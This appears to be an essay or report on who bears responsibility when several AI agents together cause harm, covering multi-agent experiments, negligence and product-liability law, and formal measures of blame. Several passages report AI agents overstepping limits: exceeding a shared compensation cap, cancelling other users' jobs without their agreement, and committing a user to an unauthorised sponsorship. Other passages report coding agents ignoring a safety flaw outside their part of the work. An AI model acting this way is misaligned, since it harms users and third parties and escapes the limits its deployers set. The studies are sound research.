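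Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how well people catch unsafe requests. They recruited 80 volunteers through social media and divided them into four groups of 20, each using a different approval screen. Each person made 12 decisions, for a total of 960. Half of the requests were unsafe, some on their face and others only in light of earlier steps.

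| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the next action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| The exact details of the next action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| The details, the user's original instructions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged around a statement of the combined consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

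Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The benefit of stating the consequence is less certain. Hossain and colleagues compared the last two groups, which had the same facts, and adjusted for differences such as the type of task. They estimated that the statement reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval ran from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it may not have helped. When the danger depended on a chain of several steps, both groups approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests.

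Better information also takes longer to read. In Huang's example of a log with forty-seven approvals, a reviewer working at the median speed would need about 13 minutes with the short descriptions and 26 minutes with the stated consequences. People who delegate work to save time may not want to spend it reviewing approvals. Unsafe requests are presumably also much rarer in practice than in the study, and people who almost always click "approve" tend to stop reading.

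A user who approves an action from a one-line description can fairly say they didn't know what it would lead to. The deployer chose that description, and often had a log that would have told the user more. The excuse is weaker for someone who had the full log, but even reviewers who had it approved about a third of the unsafe requests, although reviewing was their only task. An approval is therefore poor evidence that the user accepted the outcome, and a deployer that relies on it as a defence should have to show what the user saw.

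### A cap that nobody enforced

The payment agent that paid 400 forged invoices had no aggregate limit. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, studied simulated companies whose written policies included one. Five customer service agents, with roles such as billing and customer retention, dealt with the same customer one after another. Each could pay compensation up to its own limit without approval. The company also capped the total for each customer at $40 a quarter, and the agents could look up earlier payments.

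The payments together exceeded the cap in 47 of 60 runs (78.3%), including runs with all ten models tested. When the agents were under more pressure to perform, they paid more and checked the payment history less often.

Each payment was within the limit of the agent that made it. The payment that took the total over the cap would have failed a check against the running total, but no control required that check. Ma and colleagues then had other AI agents diagnose the failure and change the workflow's controls, without changing the model that the service agents used. In 20 new runs, the total never exceeded the cap. The retest used only one model, but it suggests that the deployer could have fixed the problem without the developer's help. If so, the customer service agents' individual limits would be a weak defence for a company that had documented a cap but relied on each agent to apply it.

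*AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) recommends that financial firms cap both each action and the total over a rolling period. If several agents use a model from the same supplier, the firm should also monitor their combined total, because an update that changes how one agent behaves would probably change the others too. Correlated errors among AI traders raise a similar concern.

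An agent's spending is easier to total than the information it can piece together. A personal assistant with permission to read its user's calendar, location, emails and contacts could combine all four to work out a relationship that none of them reveals alone. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that permissions have to cover what an agent derives from its sources as well as which sources it may open. This is hard to do without making the assistant less useful, because combining information is a large part of its job.

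### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

When deployers divide a job among several agents, each may do its part as instructed while nobody checks the result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. The team's manager split the job into eight parts and gave one to each of eight coders. The agents shared a folder, but the coders could not message one another.

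One job was to write a program that decides which patients in intensive care to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In this simulated hospital, treating a patient cost $4,000, discharging one cost $500, and a missed case was fatal. The agents' targets were to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient.

Nobody could meet both requirements. Of the 100 patients in the final test, 28 had sepsis, so the program had to treat at least 27 people. Even if it treated nobody else, the average cost per patient would be (27 × $4,000 + 73 × $500) / 100 = $1,445.

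The teams' programs generally caught fewer cases than the single agents'. With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the team missed 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients than the single agent, a difference of about 59 percentage points. The difference was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6.

The models ranked differently on a second job, a news recommender that had to balance page views against misinformation. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. Developers can't predict how a team of agents will behave by testing only single agents, and they learn little about how a team will behave on one task by testing it on another.

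Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. The teams were less likely to test the finished program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to fix the problem once they had found it. Some agents saw the problem but ignored it or passed it on because it was outside their part of the work. Developers usually want agents to stay within an assigned task, since an agent that changes whatever it likes is also dangerous, but in a team this habit can create a problem of many hands.

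Once the researchers accounted statistically for whether anyone had tested, discovered and tried to fix the problem, 84% of the average gap disappeared. That figure may be too high because the Claude model that searched the transcripts for these behaviours had access to each program's score. The scores could have influenced its findings, although it had to quote evidence. In the recommender job, the same behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one of the five models.

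Stronger evidence comes from changing who was responsible. When the manager named one coder as safety lead and gave it authority to change any file, the share of sepsis cases caught rose by an average of 26 percentage points. That is slightly more than the average gap of 24 points between a team and a single agent, though the effect varied across models. Having the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements added 15 points, and the lead and document together added 32. Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, and neither did having the coders review one another's work.

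These results give some support to Thompson's proposal to appoint named overseers. They also suggest that, at least for these agents, an overseer helps because it has a different job. The safety lead used the same model as the rest of the team, so its judgment was no better than theirs, and it could still miss whatever they would miss. Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, warn that AI supervisors can inherit the biases of the agents they monitor.

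If a real hospital used such a team, the deployer would have little excuse for not putting anyone in charge of the whole program, especially now that researchers have published an easy remedy. Whoever set the two targets would share the blame. The agents could not meet both, and a user who sets conflicting targets should say which matters more when the alternative is letting patients die.

### Agents that work for different people

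A company can appoint a safety lead for its own agents, but agents that serve different people may have no common manager. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) studied groups of agents that each worked for a different user but drew on the same resource. They built 77 scenarios in four settings and tested up to five models in each. For comparison, they had a single agent, the coordinator, serve all the users.

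The table shows the results for two of the models. The separate agents could send one another messages. For the first two resources, the figures are percentages of the best possible result. For the clinic, they are the percentage of cases in which an urgent patient got an appointment in time and the displaced patient got a new one.

| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
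|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Queue for software changes | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

The computing budget most resembles the fund with 400 depositors. In one scenario, four researchers shared a budget of 100 million tokens, the units of text that language models process, but their 92 jobs needed 288 million. Each agent could start its own user's jobs. But if all the jobs used tokens in proportion to their size, the budget would run out when each was about a third done, and any job useful only when complete would be worthless. In the experiment, spending on unfinished work was the factor most closely associated with the lower scores of larger groups.

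Larger groups also had the opposite problem of agents not acting at all. When the number of agents rose from four to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever did anything fell from 66% to 10%.

The shared tool let agents stop or shrink other users' jobs, and some did so without those users' agreement. The OpenAI and Qwen models did this between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, compared with 0.59 times for Sonnet 5 and never for Opus 5. Another language model judged whether the users had agreed, and nobody checked its judgments against human ones. Runs with this kind of interference usually produced more value overall than runs of the same scenario without it. The users whose jobs were cut without their agreement were worse off, and they would have a fair complaint against whoever ran the shared system and let any agent cancel anyone's work.

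In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged meals and bookings for groups in which one user had a particular request, sometimes for safety reasons, such as eating early because of a medication schedule. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did. Other agents usually sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent had received it before ordering in only 47–67% of cases. The person who missed a meal had told their agent, and their agent had told the others, so neither had done anything wrong.

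Paliskara and colleagues found a remedy for each setting, and the remedies indicate who could have prevented the loss:

- For the computing budget, they added a lead agent with no jobs of its own. When they told it to rank jobs by value, groups of four and eight did better than the coordinator.
- In the clinic, they told every agent not to fob urgent patients off with an alternative to a same-day visit, to act on information from other callers and to book before ending the call. Success rose from 71% to 95% with Opus 5 and from 65% to 92% with Sonnet 5, well above the coordinator in both cases.
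- For the group orders, they blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. They then repeated runs that had failed. With the block, 73% of the Opus 5 runs now honoured the request, compared with 46% when they simply ran them again.

The clinic result shows that separate agents do not necessarily do worse, and that a clinic using them could do much better just by changing their instructions. The checkout block is different because only the company that runs the ordering platform could have installed it, and that company may not have built the agents or the models.

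Agents can also get in each other's way because they are too similar. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), groups of nine agents chose where to send their requests and could complete up to eight jobs. In some groups all nine agents saw the same number, and in others each saw a different one. Groups using OpenAI's Sol model completed an average of 5.1 jobs when the number was shared and 7.3 when the numbers differed. With Gemini the figures were 5.5 and 7.3, but a third model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever it saw.

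The researchers used the same set of prompts in both conditions and changed only how they divided them among the groups, so testing the agents one at a time could not have revealed which groups would do badly. Giving the agents different numbers is an easy fix, but someone has to know that the nine agents are a group.

An individual user bears little responsibility in such cases, since they can't see the other agents and have only asked for what they want. Developers can do more, such as testing their models in groups or, as Paliskara and colleagues suggest, training agents to consider the welfare of other agents and their users. But a developer doesn't know where its model will meet others, and the group may include competitors' models. The operator of the shared calendar, budget or shopping cart can see all the agents that use it and can change its rules, so it is usually the best candidate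 for responsibility, provided that it knew, or should have known, that agents were using the system.

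## What courts and liability laws say about following the rules

The operator of a shared calendar or a trading platform may be the fairest party to blame for a combined harm, but the people who lost money can recover it only if the law makes the operator pay. Most such claims rest on negligence, so the victim has to show that the defendant failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. A defendant who broke no rule will usually raise a compliance defence on the first point.

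### Two tugs without working radios

In March 1928, the tugs Montrose and Hooper were each towing three coal barges from Norfolk, Virginia, to New York. A gale blew up off New Jersey, and the last barge in each line sank. The weather bureau had twice forecast rising winds, and four other tows had taken shelter behind the Delaware Breakwater. The tugs' masters missed the forecasts because the only radio receivers on board were their own private sets, which were out of order. Only one company on the coast routinely equipped its tugs with receivers.

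The tugs' owner could therefore say that it had done what most of the business did. In *The T.J. Hooper*, Judge Learned Hand (1932) rejected this defence. He accepted that common practice is usually reasonable, but wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices", and that courts must decide in the end what care requires. A federal statute on ships' radios required transmitters for calling for help, so Hand thought it had no bearing on whether a tug should be able to receive forecasts.

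His point about the statute also applies to the payment agent. A $1,000 cap guards against one large mistake, so staying within it is poor evidence of care to avoid 400 small ones.

The barges were also unfit for the voyage because they leaked and their pumps failed. Hand thought sound barges would probably have survived the gale. Each loss resulted from both a leaky barge and a tug that had missed the forecast, and the court held tug and barge jointly liable to the owners of the coal.

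### Should obeying a regulator be enough?

In American courts, obeying a safety statute or regulation is only evidence of care, so a jury may still find that a careful person would have done more. Breaking one is usually negligence, or at least evidence of it.

Some people want compliance to be a stronger defence. A regulator employs specialists and can weigh a rule's costs and benefits for everyone, whereas a jury sees one injured person and already knows that the harm occurred. Firms also need to know in advance which precautions are enough. If any jury can add a requirement after the event, a firm may waste money on useless precautions or withdraw a useful product. This resembles the complaint about fair notice in the electricity cases.

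The usual argument against making compliance a complete defence is that most safety rules are minimum standards. Regulators write them slowly, often with information from the firms they regulate, and a firm may learn of a new danger years before the rule changes. If following the existing rule protected the firm from all liability, it would have little reason to act on what it knows.

The reply is especially strong when many actions together cause the harm, because a rule about single actions is rarely evidence that anyone considered their combined effect. The defence deserves more weight when the rule-maker considered the danger that occurred. For instance, an exchange that applied the price bands correctly can point out that regulators set them with the whole market in mind.

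Reasonable care can also include allowing for what other people will do. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) quote a section of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law on civil wrongs, under which conduct can be careless because it "foreseeably combines with" someone else's improper conduct. They give the example of a man who hands his car keys to a drunk. Leaving a payment agent unwatched all weekend could be careless in the same way, since fraudsters are foreseeable. The fund's depositors are harder to hold liable on this basis because the others' withdrawals were proper. A victim would have to show that an ordinary firm should have foreseen the run.

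### Three people and a parked car

A careless defendant is liable only for harm that the carelessness caused. Courts normally use the but-for test to decide this. Robertson (2009) explains in *Causation in the Restatement (Third) of Torts* that the court imagines the defendant behaving with just enough care, changes nothing else, and asks whether the victim would probably have escaped the injury. A driver who hits a pedestrian at 57 miles an hour in a 50 zone has broken the limit, but he is not liable for speeding if the same injury would have happened at 50.

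The but-for test works well unless several people together do more than enough to cause the harm. Suppose three strangers each carelessly lean on a car parked at the edge of a mountain, each with half the force needed to move it, and it rolls over the edge. Any two of them would have been enough to move it, so under the test none of the three caused the fall, even though the car would be safe if none of them had been there.

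The Restatement repairs this by looking at smaller groups. Call the three Ann, Ben and Carl:

1. Ann and Ben together supply enough force to move the car.
2. Without Ann, Ben alone does not.
3. Ann's push was therefore necessary to a group that was sufficient, and this makes it a cause.
4. The same reasoning applies to Ben and Carl.

Lawyers call this the NESS test, for "necessary element of a sufficient set". It settles only causation, so each person must also have been negligent to be liable. If visitors had seen a sign saying that the car was bolted to the ground, leaning on it might have been reasonable, and the owner would then have no negligence claim against them. Similarly, the fund depositors' withdrawals can pass the NESS test, but no firm was careless, so the 150 unpaid firms would recover nothing from the others.

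Robertson thinks the repair goes too far. In his example, seven people each supply 33% of the necessary force and Harriet supplies 1%. Any three of the seven reach 99%, so Harriet completes a sufficient group and counts as a cause. The Restatement accepts this result but would excuse her because her contribution was trivial. That works when one person contributes far less than the others. If everyone's contribution is tiny, as in the fund, the exception would excuse everybody unless a court compared the contributions with one another.

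Missing safeguards create a similar problem. In a 1928 Alabama case, a rental company supplied a car with no brakes, and the driver hit someone without pressing the brake pedal. Working brakes alone would not have prevented the accident, since he didn't try to use them, and pressing the pedal would not have prevented it either, since the car had no brakes. The court cleared the company, and the same reasoning would have cleared the driver. The legal scholar William Prosser suggested that each should pay for having destroyed the victim's claim against the other, but Robertson found little support for this in the courts.

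The same could happen with AI agents. If a deployer's approval screen hides an action's consequences and the user approves everything without reading, each can say that the other's failure made their own irrelevant.

The but-for test can also weaken people's reason to be careful. Lando and Schweizer (2021), in *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers*, consider two people, either of whom could carelessly start a fire big enough to destroy a house. Each has a reason to be careful if they expect the other to be, because a lone fire-starter would have to pay for the house. But if both expect the other to be careless, neither gains by taking care, since the house will burn anyway and neither will be liable under the test. Economists had known since 1980 that the outcome where both are careful is stable. Lando and Schweizer show that the outcome where both are careless can be stable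 too, but not under the NESS test when people act at the same time.

### Small discharges into one creek

Pollution cases come closer to punishing actions that are harmless one at a time. In Warren v. Parkhurst (New York, 1904), 26 mill owners had each discharged a "merely nominal" amount of waste into a creek, which became foul and useless. The court evidently believed that no single mill had made a noticeable difference. It still ruled against the owners, treating them as if they had acted together because each had known that the others were doing the same and that the combined waste would ruin the creek.

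Robertson rightly regards this as a considerable stretch of the idea of acting together, but the emphasis on knowledge makes sense. A mill owner who knows about the other 25 can't fairly judge his own waste as if his were the only mill. A broker that gives 400 AI traders the same stop-loss threshold has similar knowledge, unlike Waddell & Reed and the fund's depositors, who didn't know what everyone else was about to do. The case still offers little help with financial losses, because it belongs to nuisance law, which protects people's use of their land.

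Negligence law handles small discharges less generously. Lando and Schweizer imagine two firms that may each emit 10 units before the law treats them as negligent. The harm, in money, is the square of the total:

| | B emits 25 | B emits 10 (its limit) | B emits nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A emits 15 | 1,600 | 625 | 225 |
| A emits 10 (its limit) | 1,225 | 400 | 100 |
| A emits nothing | 625 | 100 | 0 |

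If two firms, A and B, may each emit up to 10 units and the harm equals the square of their total emissions, the harm is 400 when both emit 10, although either alone would have caused only 100. Neither has been negligent, so the victims bear all of it. If A emits 15 and B emits 25, the harm is 1,600. Under the but-for test, each firm pays for the harm that would have been avoided had it kept to its limit. A pays 1,600 − 1,225 = 375 and B pays 1,600 − 625 = 975, so the victims bear the remaining 250.

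*Sharing Responsibility Instead of Allocating Blame* (Friedman, 2018) proposes dividing liability by how much each party's actions raised the chance of an accident. Because this rule doesn't depend on blame, it could in principle apply to firms that kept to their limits. It would require a way to calculate each party's share.

### Who pays when several people are liable?

Suppose the car on the mountain was worth $90,000 and a court finds Ann, Ben and Carl equally at fault. Ann has insurance, Ben is bankrupt and Carl has disappeared.

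Under joint and several liability, the owner can collect the full $90,000 from Ann. She may then try to recover $30,000 each from Ben and Carl, but she will probably pay for everything. Under several liability, Ann owes only $30,000, and the owner loses the other $60,000. The choice between these rules determines who bears the risk that a wrongdoer can't pay. Many American states have limited or abolished joint and several liability, partly because it can be harsh on a wealthy defendant with a small share of the fault.

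Some courts hold a defendant liable for all of a victim's injuries when they can't tell who caused which. In a 1961 Michigan case, two cars hit a woman's vehicle about 30 seconds apart. The state's supreme court held that if a jury could not reasonably divide her injuries between the collisions, the second driver was liable for all of them, including any she already had when he arrived. A similar rule could help someone harmed by several companies' AI agents when no one can tell from the logs which agent did what. It would apply only if the law already held at least one of the companies liable.

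### The EU's new product liability rules

Product liability depends on whether a product was defective, not on whether anyone was careless. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces rules from 1985 for products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. (A correction in May 2026 changed the original date of 9 December.) Older products remain under the old rules.

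Article 4 of the European Union's *Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) includes software in the definition of a product. According to the preamble to the September 2024 text, this applies to software on a device or in the cloud, and providers of AI systems count as manufacturers. Free and open-source software is exempt if nobody supplies it commercially.

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider the foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Suppose a smart heater switches on when a room cools, and a smart window opens when the air is stale. One windy night the window opens, the room cools, and a curtain blows onto the heater and catches fire. Both devices worked as documented, but a court could find one or both defective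 because their makers should have foreseen the combination.

The court must also consider a product's ability to keep learning. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for harm that behaviour causes. This closes much of the responsibility gap that worried Matthias, at least for compensation.

The compliance defence is narrow. Article 11 protects a manufacturer if the defect "is due to compliance of the product with legal requirements", and according to the preamble, compliance must be "precisely the reason" for the defect. If a law ordered driverless cars to stop at every unlit traffic light until a remote assistant answered, a manufacturer might have this defence when a stopped car caused an injury. A law that merely allowed the cars to stop would not be enough. Breaking a mandatory safety rule creates a presumption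 that the product was defective, if the rule was meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred. As in American negligence law, breaking a rule therefore counts against a manufacturer more than following one protects it.

Another defence could matter more when products cause harm in combination. A manufacturer is not liable if the best scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the country concerned has removed this defence. Some dangers appear only when many products interact, so a manufacturer might plausibly argue that nobody could have found them by testing its product. Published experiments on groups of agents weaken that argument.

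If several parties are liable, Articles 12 to 14 let the victim recover the full amount from any of them, and whoever pays can seek contributions from the rest. A third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce what a manufacturer owes, though the victim's own carelessness can. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court must presume a defect, a causal link or both once the victim shows that they are likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut the presumption.

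The directive, however, doesn't cover most of the losses in the cases so far. Article 6 covers death, injury, damage to property that isn't used exclusively for work, and the loss of data that isn't used for work. Only natural persons can claim, and the preamble excludes pure economic loss, meaning lost money that doesn't result from one of these kinds of damage. The payment agent's owner, the fund's depositors, investors caught in a crash, customers who paid too much, and the executive whom Matthias's lift left on the 34th floor would all have to rely on other laws. Someone whose AI agent deleted private family photographs might have a claim, but Lemkin's records of executives were presumably business data.

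### California removes one excuse

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, rules out one defense. Under section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill, called it "a simple but powerful guardrail" in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025).

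AB 316 is simple but limited. Defendants may still argue that they didn't cause the harm, that they couldn't have foreseen it or that somebody else was at fault. The law firm Baker Botts describes the ban as "narrow but targeted". According to a California Legislature analysis (2025), existing law already made people responsible for injuries caused by a lack of ordinary care. AB 316 leaves that standard in place and creates no new duty.

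AB 316 stops companies from using an agent's autonomy as a defense, but it leaves a combined harm uncompensated if nobody was careless. For example, an investor whose AI agent is one of 400 that sell into a crash can no longer argue that the agent decided to sell, but she would probably win by arguing that she had no way of knowing about the other 399.

### Proposals for AI agents

In *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, Gabison and Xian (2025) start from the law on delegating work. A company that delegates to an AI agent could be liable for choosing an unsuitable one or for supervising it badly. It could also be vicariously liable, as an employer is for wrongs that an employee commits at work. If several providers' agents cause harm and a court can't separate their contributions, Gabison and Xian expect it to apply joint and several liability. A platform's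 liability would depend on how much control it has over the agents.

In one example, a man hires a company to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. The company's agent arranges a flight with a second company's agent and a drone with a third's, and no person takes part in the decisions. The drone malfunctions, drops the package and injures a passer-by, who sues all four parties.

That example involves an ordinary malfunction. If every agent had worked as intended, the passer-by would find it harder to prove negligence. Gabison and Xian suggest that a court might infer carelessness from the accident itself, or treat groups of agents as a risky activity and impose strict liability. Strict liability would help her most, because she could be compensated even if everyone took care. But their analysis is for systems of up to tens of agents with assigned roles, not markets where thousands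 of strangers' agents meet. In such a market, it isn't clear whom victims could sue unless a platform controlled the agents.

Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, proposes that courts read the agent's log to find the step where it went beyond the task its user had authorised. His main example is a man who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend.

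Yao proposes four questions about the harmful step. Did a person set an overall goal? Does a chain of subgoals or tool calls connect that goal to the step? Was the step within the agent's permissions? Did it cross a high-risk boundary, such as a large financial commitment, without confirmation?

In the Davos case, the sponsorship was a means to the user's goal, but he had not authorised it. Yao compares the agent to an independent contractor, whose client is generally not liable for the contractor's methods. The developer or deployer could be liable for letting the agent make such a commitment without a spending cap or a confirmation. If the agent had replaced the user's goal with a different one, Yao would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. Yao would also require developers to keep tamper-evident logs, and a court could hold missing records against whoever controlled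 them.

This method is good for finding a single bad step, but the payment agent's log doesn't contain one. The company wanted its invoices paid, every payment served that goal and was within the agent's permissions, and $1,000 may not be enough to count as high-risk. Yao lists spending caps and tool-call budgets among the safeguards developers should provide, and either could limit the total. Without one, payments that add up to a $400,000 loss could pass all four questions.

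Interaction between agents is a bigger problem for Yao's method. The fund's collapse would produce 400 separate logs, each ending in a withdrawal the firm had authorised. Yao acknowledges that logs will become more complicated when agents delegate to one another. He also says strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would be better for victims when the liable party can't pay.

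## Calculating each party's share of responsibility

Friedman proposed dividing liability by how much each party raised the chance of an accident. Computer scientists have developed several formulas that a court could use to do this. Philosophers have argued about whether someone can be at fault if their action changed nothing.

Suppose ten farms draw water from a river upstream of a village, and each has a permit to run one pump. The river can supply the village and seven pumps. If eight or more run on the same day, the taps go dry and the village spends $10,000 on water from tankers. One hot day all ten farms run their pumps, as their permits allow.

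Saving the village's supply would have required at least three of the ten farms to leave their pumps off. No farm could have prevented the harm alone, so under the but-for test none of them caused it.

### How close was each farm to being decisive?

The computer scientists Chockler and Halpern (2018), in *Responsibility and Blame*, whose journal version dates from 2004, score how close an agent came to deciding the outcome:

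degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

Here k is the smallest number of other changes needed before this agent's action becomes decisive. For any one farm:

1. With all ten pumps running, switching off this farm's pump leaves nine, and the village still goes dry.
2. If two other farms had left their pumps off, eight would have run.
3. Switching off this farm's pump would then have left seven, and the village would have had water. So k = 2 and the farm scores 1/3.

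Each of the ten farms scores 1/3. The scores add up to 3.33 rather than 1, so they can't be used to divide a bill. A farm's score also depends on how many others pumped. With nine pumps running, each of the nine farms would score 1/2, and with eight, each would score 1. Similarly, each voter in an 11–0 election scores 1/6, while each voter for the winner of a 6–5 election scores 1.

Chockler and Halpern note that American courts sometimes reject the intuition that each person bears less responsibility when more people are involved. Under a standard legal principle, a wrongdoer's responsibility doesn't shrink just because another wrongdoer also caused the injury.

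The score also ignores how much each agent contributed. In Robertson's example of the car on the mountain, seven people each supply 33% of the force needed to move it and Harriet supplies 1%. Each person's push would become decisive only if four others stood back, so all eight people, including Harriet, score 1/5. Chockler and Halpern suggest a weighted version, which divides a person's contribution by that contribution plus the least that others would have to withdraw to make it decisive. Harriet then scores 1 / (1 + 132), or less than 1%, and each of the others scores 33 / (33 + 100), or about 25%.

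### What the farm expected

Chockler and Halpern measure blame separately from responsibility. An agent's degree of blame is its average degree of responsibility across the situations it considered possible before it acted, weighted by how likely it thought each was. In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner and kill him. Only one rifle holds live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. If each marksman thinks he is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

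Suppose a farm thought that each of the other nine was as likely to pump as not. The nine farms then have 512 equally likely combinations of on and off. Exactly seven others pump in 36 of these, eight in 9 and all nine in 1. In every other combination the village keeps its water. The farm's blame is:

(36 × 1 + 9 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3) / 512 = 0.08

Other beliefs give other results:

| What the farm believed about the other nine | Degree of blame | Chance that its own pump would be decisive |
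|---|---|---|
| None will pump | 0 | 0 |
| Each has a 50% chance of pumping | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| Each has an 80% chance of pumping | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Exactly seven will pump | 1 | 1 |
| All nine will pump | 0.33 | 0 |

A farm that had no idea the others existed gets no blame, although its degree of responsibility is still 1/3. Blame is highest when the farm expects exactly seven other pumps, because its own pump would then determine whether the harm occurs, and it falls if the farm expects more.

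The formula can use either what the agent believed or what it should have believed. Chockler and Halpern imagine a doctor who gives a patient a drug that is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 based on what the doctor knew, but high if the doctor should have read about the danger and checked. A farmer who can see nine other pumps from the fields is in much the same position. A negligence case would be about which set of beliefs to use, and the formula doesn't determine that.

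The last column of the table is the basis of another measure of blame, by Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. It depends on how much the agent thought its action raised the chance of harm, and blame is reduced if acting differently would have required a sacrifice. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, show where this measure goes wrong. A hundred fishermen live by a lake whose fish will all die if ten or more of the men overfish. Each expects at least ten others to overfish, decides that his own restraint would be useless, and overfishes too. The measure assigns each man close to zero blame, and his belief was reasonable, since it came true, but the fishermen as a group are clearly to blame.

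Friedenberg and Halpern therefore start with the group and ask what it would have cost its members to coordinate:

group blame = reduction in the chance of harm × (N − extra cost) / N

N sets how heavily the cost counts. Suppose the ten farms could have agreed on a rota that cut the chance of a dry village from 1 to 0.1 and cost them $200 in all. If N is $1,000, the group's blame is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. If the farms had no way of reaching one another, the group's blame is close to zero. This seems a better treatment of the farm that expected all nine others, because it is based on a remedy that might have worked.

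The calculation can also assign blame to people who behaved well. In one example from the paper, a committee of seven rejects a bill that all its members think should pass. A member who voted against it gets a blame score of 0.073. A member with the same beliefs who voted for it still gets 0.022, because she could have put pressure on the others.

### Shares that add up to one

Friedenberg and Halpern divide a group's blame among its members using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in 1953 for sharing out the gains from cooperation. The calculation treats the farms as if they switched on their pumps one at a time in a random order, and assigns the whole harm to the farm whose pump dries up the river. That is always the eighth farm. Each farm is eighth in a tenth of the possible orders, so each gets 1/10 of the blame, or $1,000 of the village's bill.

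The general formula gives the same answer. For n agents, it adds up, over every group S of the other agents, the extra harm that agent i causes by joining:

share of i = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ harm(S with i) − harm(S) ]

Only groups of seven matter. There are 36 of them, each with a weight of 7! × 2! / 10! = 1/360, so their total weight is 36/360 = 1/10.

The best argument for the Shapley value is that no other rule satisfies three reasonable conditions. The shares must add up to the group's total, renaming the agents must not change their shares, and an agent that adds at least as much to every group's blame in one scenario as in another must get at least as large a share. Anyone who rejects the results must reject at least one of these conditions. Friedenberg and Halpern think the philosopher David Cooper would reject the first. Cooper compared some group wrongs to a stew,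 whose flavour comes from the combination and can't be divided among the ingredients.

Equal shares seem fair for ten identical pumps but less fair for Harriet. Any four of the eight people by the car can move it, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1/8 of the responsibility, however hard they push.

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) also shows that an agent can receive a larger share of the blame for doing better. Suppose an agent can wait for a partner and earn $10 if the partner arrives, or do a small job alone and earn $1 either way. The partner doesn't arrive. If the agent waited, the team earned nothing and the agent's share of the loss is $0.50. If it did the small job, the team earned $1, but the agent's share is $4.50 because it gave up the chance of $10. A company that penalised its agents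 by Shapley share would therefore give this agent an incentive to wait.

The alternatives that Triantafyllou and colleagues examine also have faults. The Banzhaf index counts how often an agent is decisive across all possible groups of the others. It gives the three equal pushers Ann, Ben and Carl 1/2 each, which adds up to one and a half times the harm. A stricter rule never assigns any group more blame than the loss it could have prevented on its own. No single farm could have prevented any of the village's $10,000 loss, so every farm's blame is zero and nobody is held responsible for it.

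Dividing the bill also doesn't settle who pays it. Under joint and several liability, the village might collect everything from one farm.

### Adding a party that could see the total

Now suppose an irrigation district issued the ten permits. It had a gauge that showed how many pumps were running and a switch that could turn them all off, but it did nothing on the hot day.

If the calculation includes only the farms, the district's share is zero, because it ran no pump. If the calculation also includes the district's failure to use the switch, the village goes dry only when at least eight pumps run and the district does nothing. In a random order of the eleven parties, the district completes the harm when at least eight farms come before it, which happens in 3 of its 11 possible positions.

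| Party | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share | Share of $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The district | 1 | 27.3% | $2,727 |
| Each farm | 1/3 | 7.3% | $727 |

The degree of responsibility is highest for the district, because it could have saved the water by itself. The Shapley value still assigns the ten farms together almost three-quarters of the responsibility. Neither measure takes into account that watching the river was the district's job. Both would give the same results if the district were replaced by an electricity company that could have cut the farms' power but had no gauge and no duty to the village.

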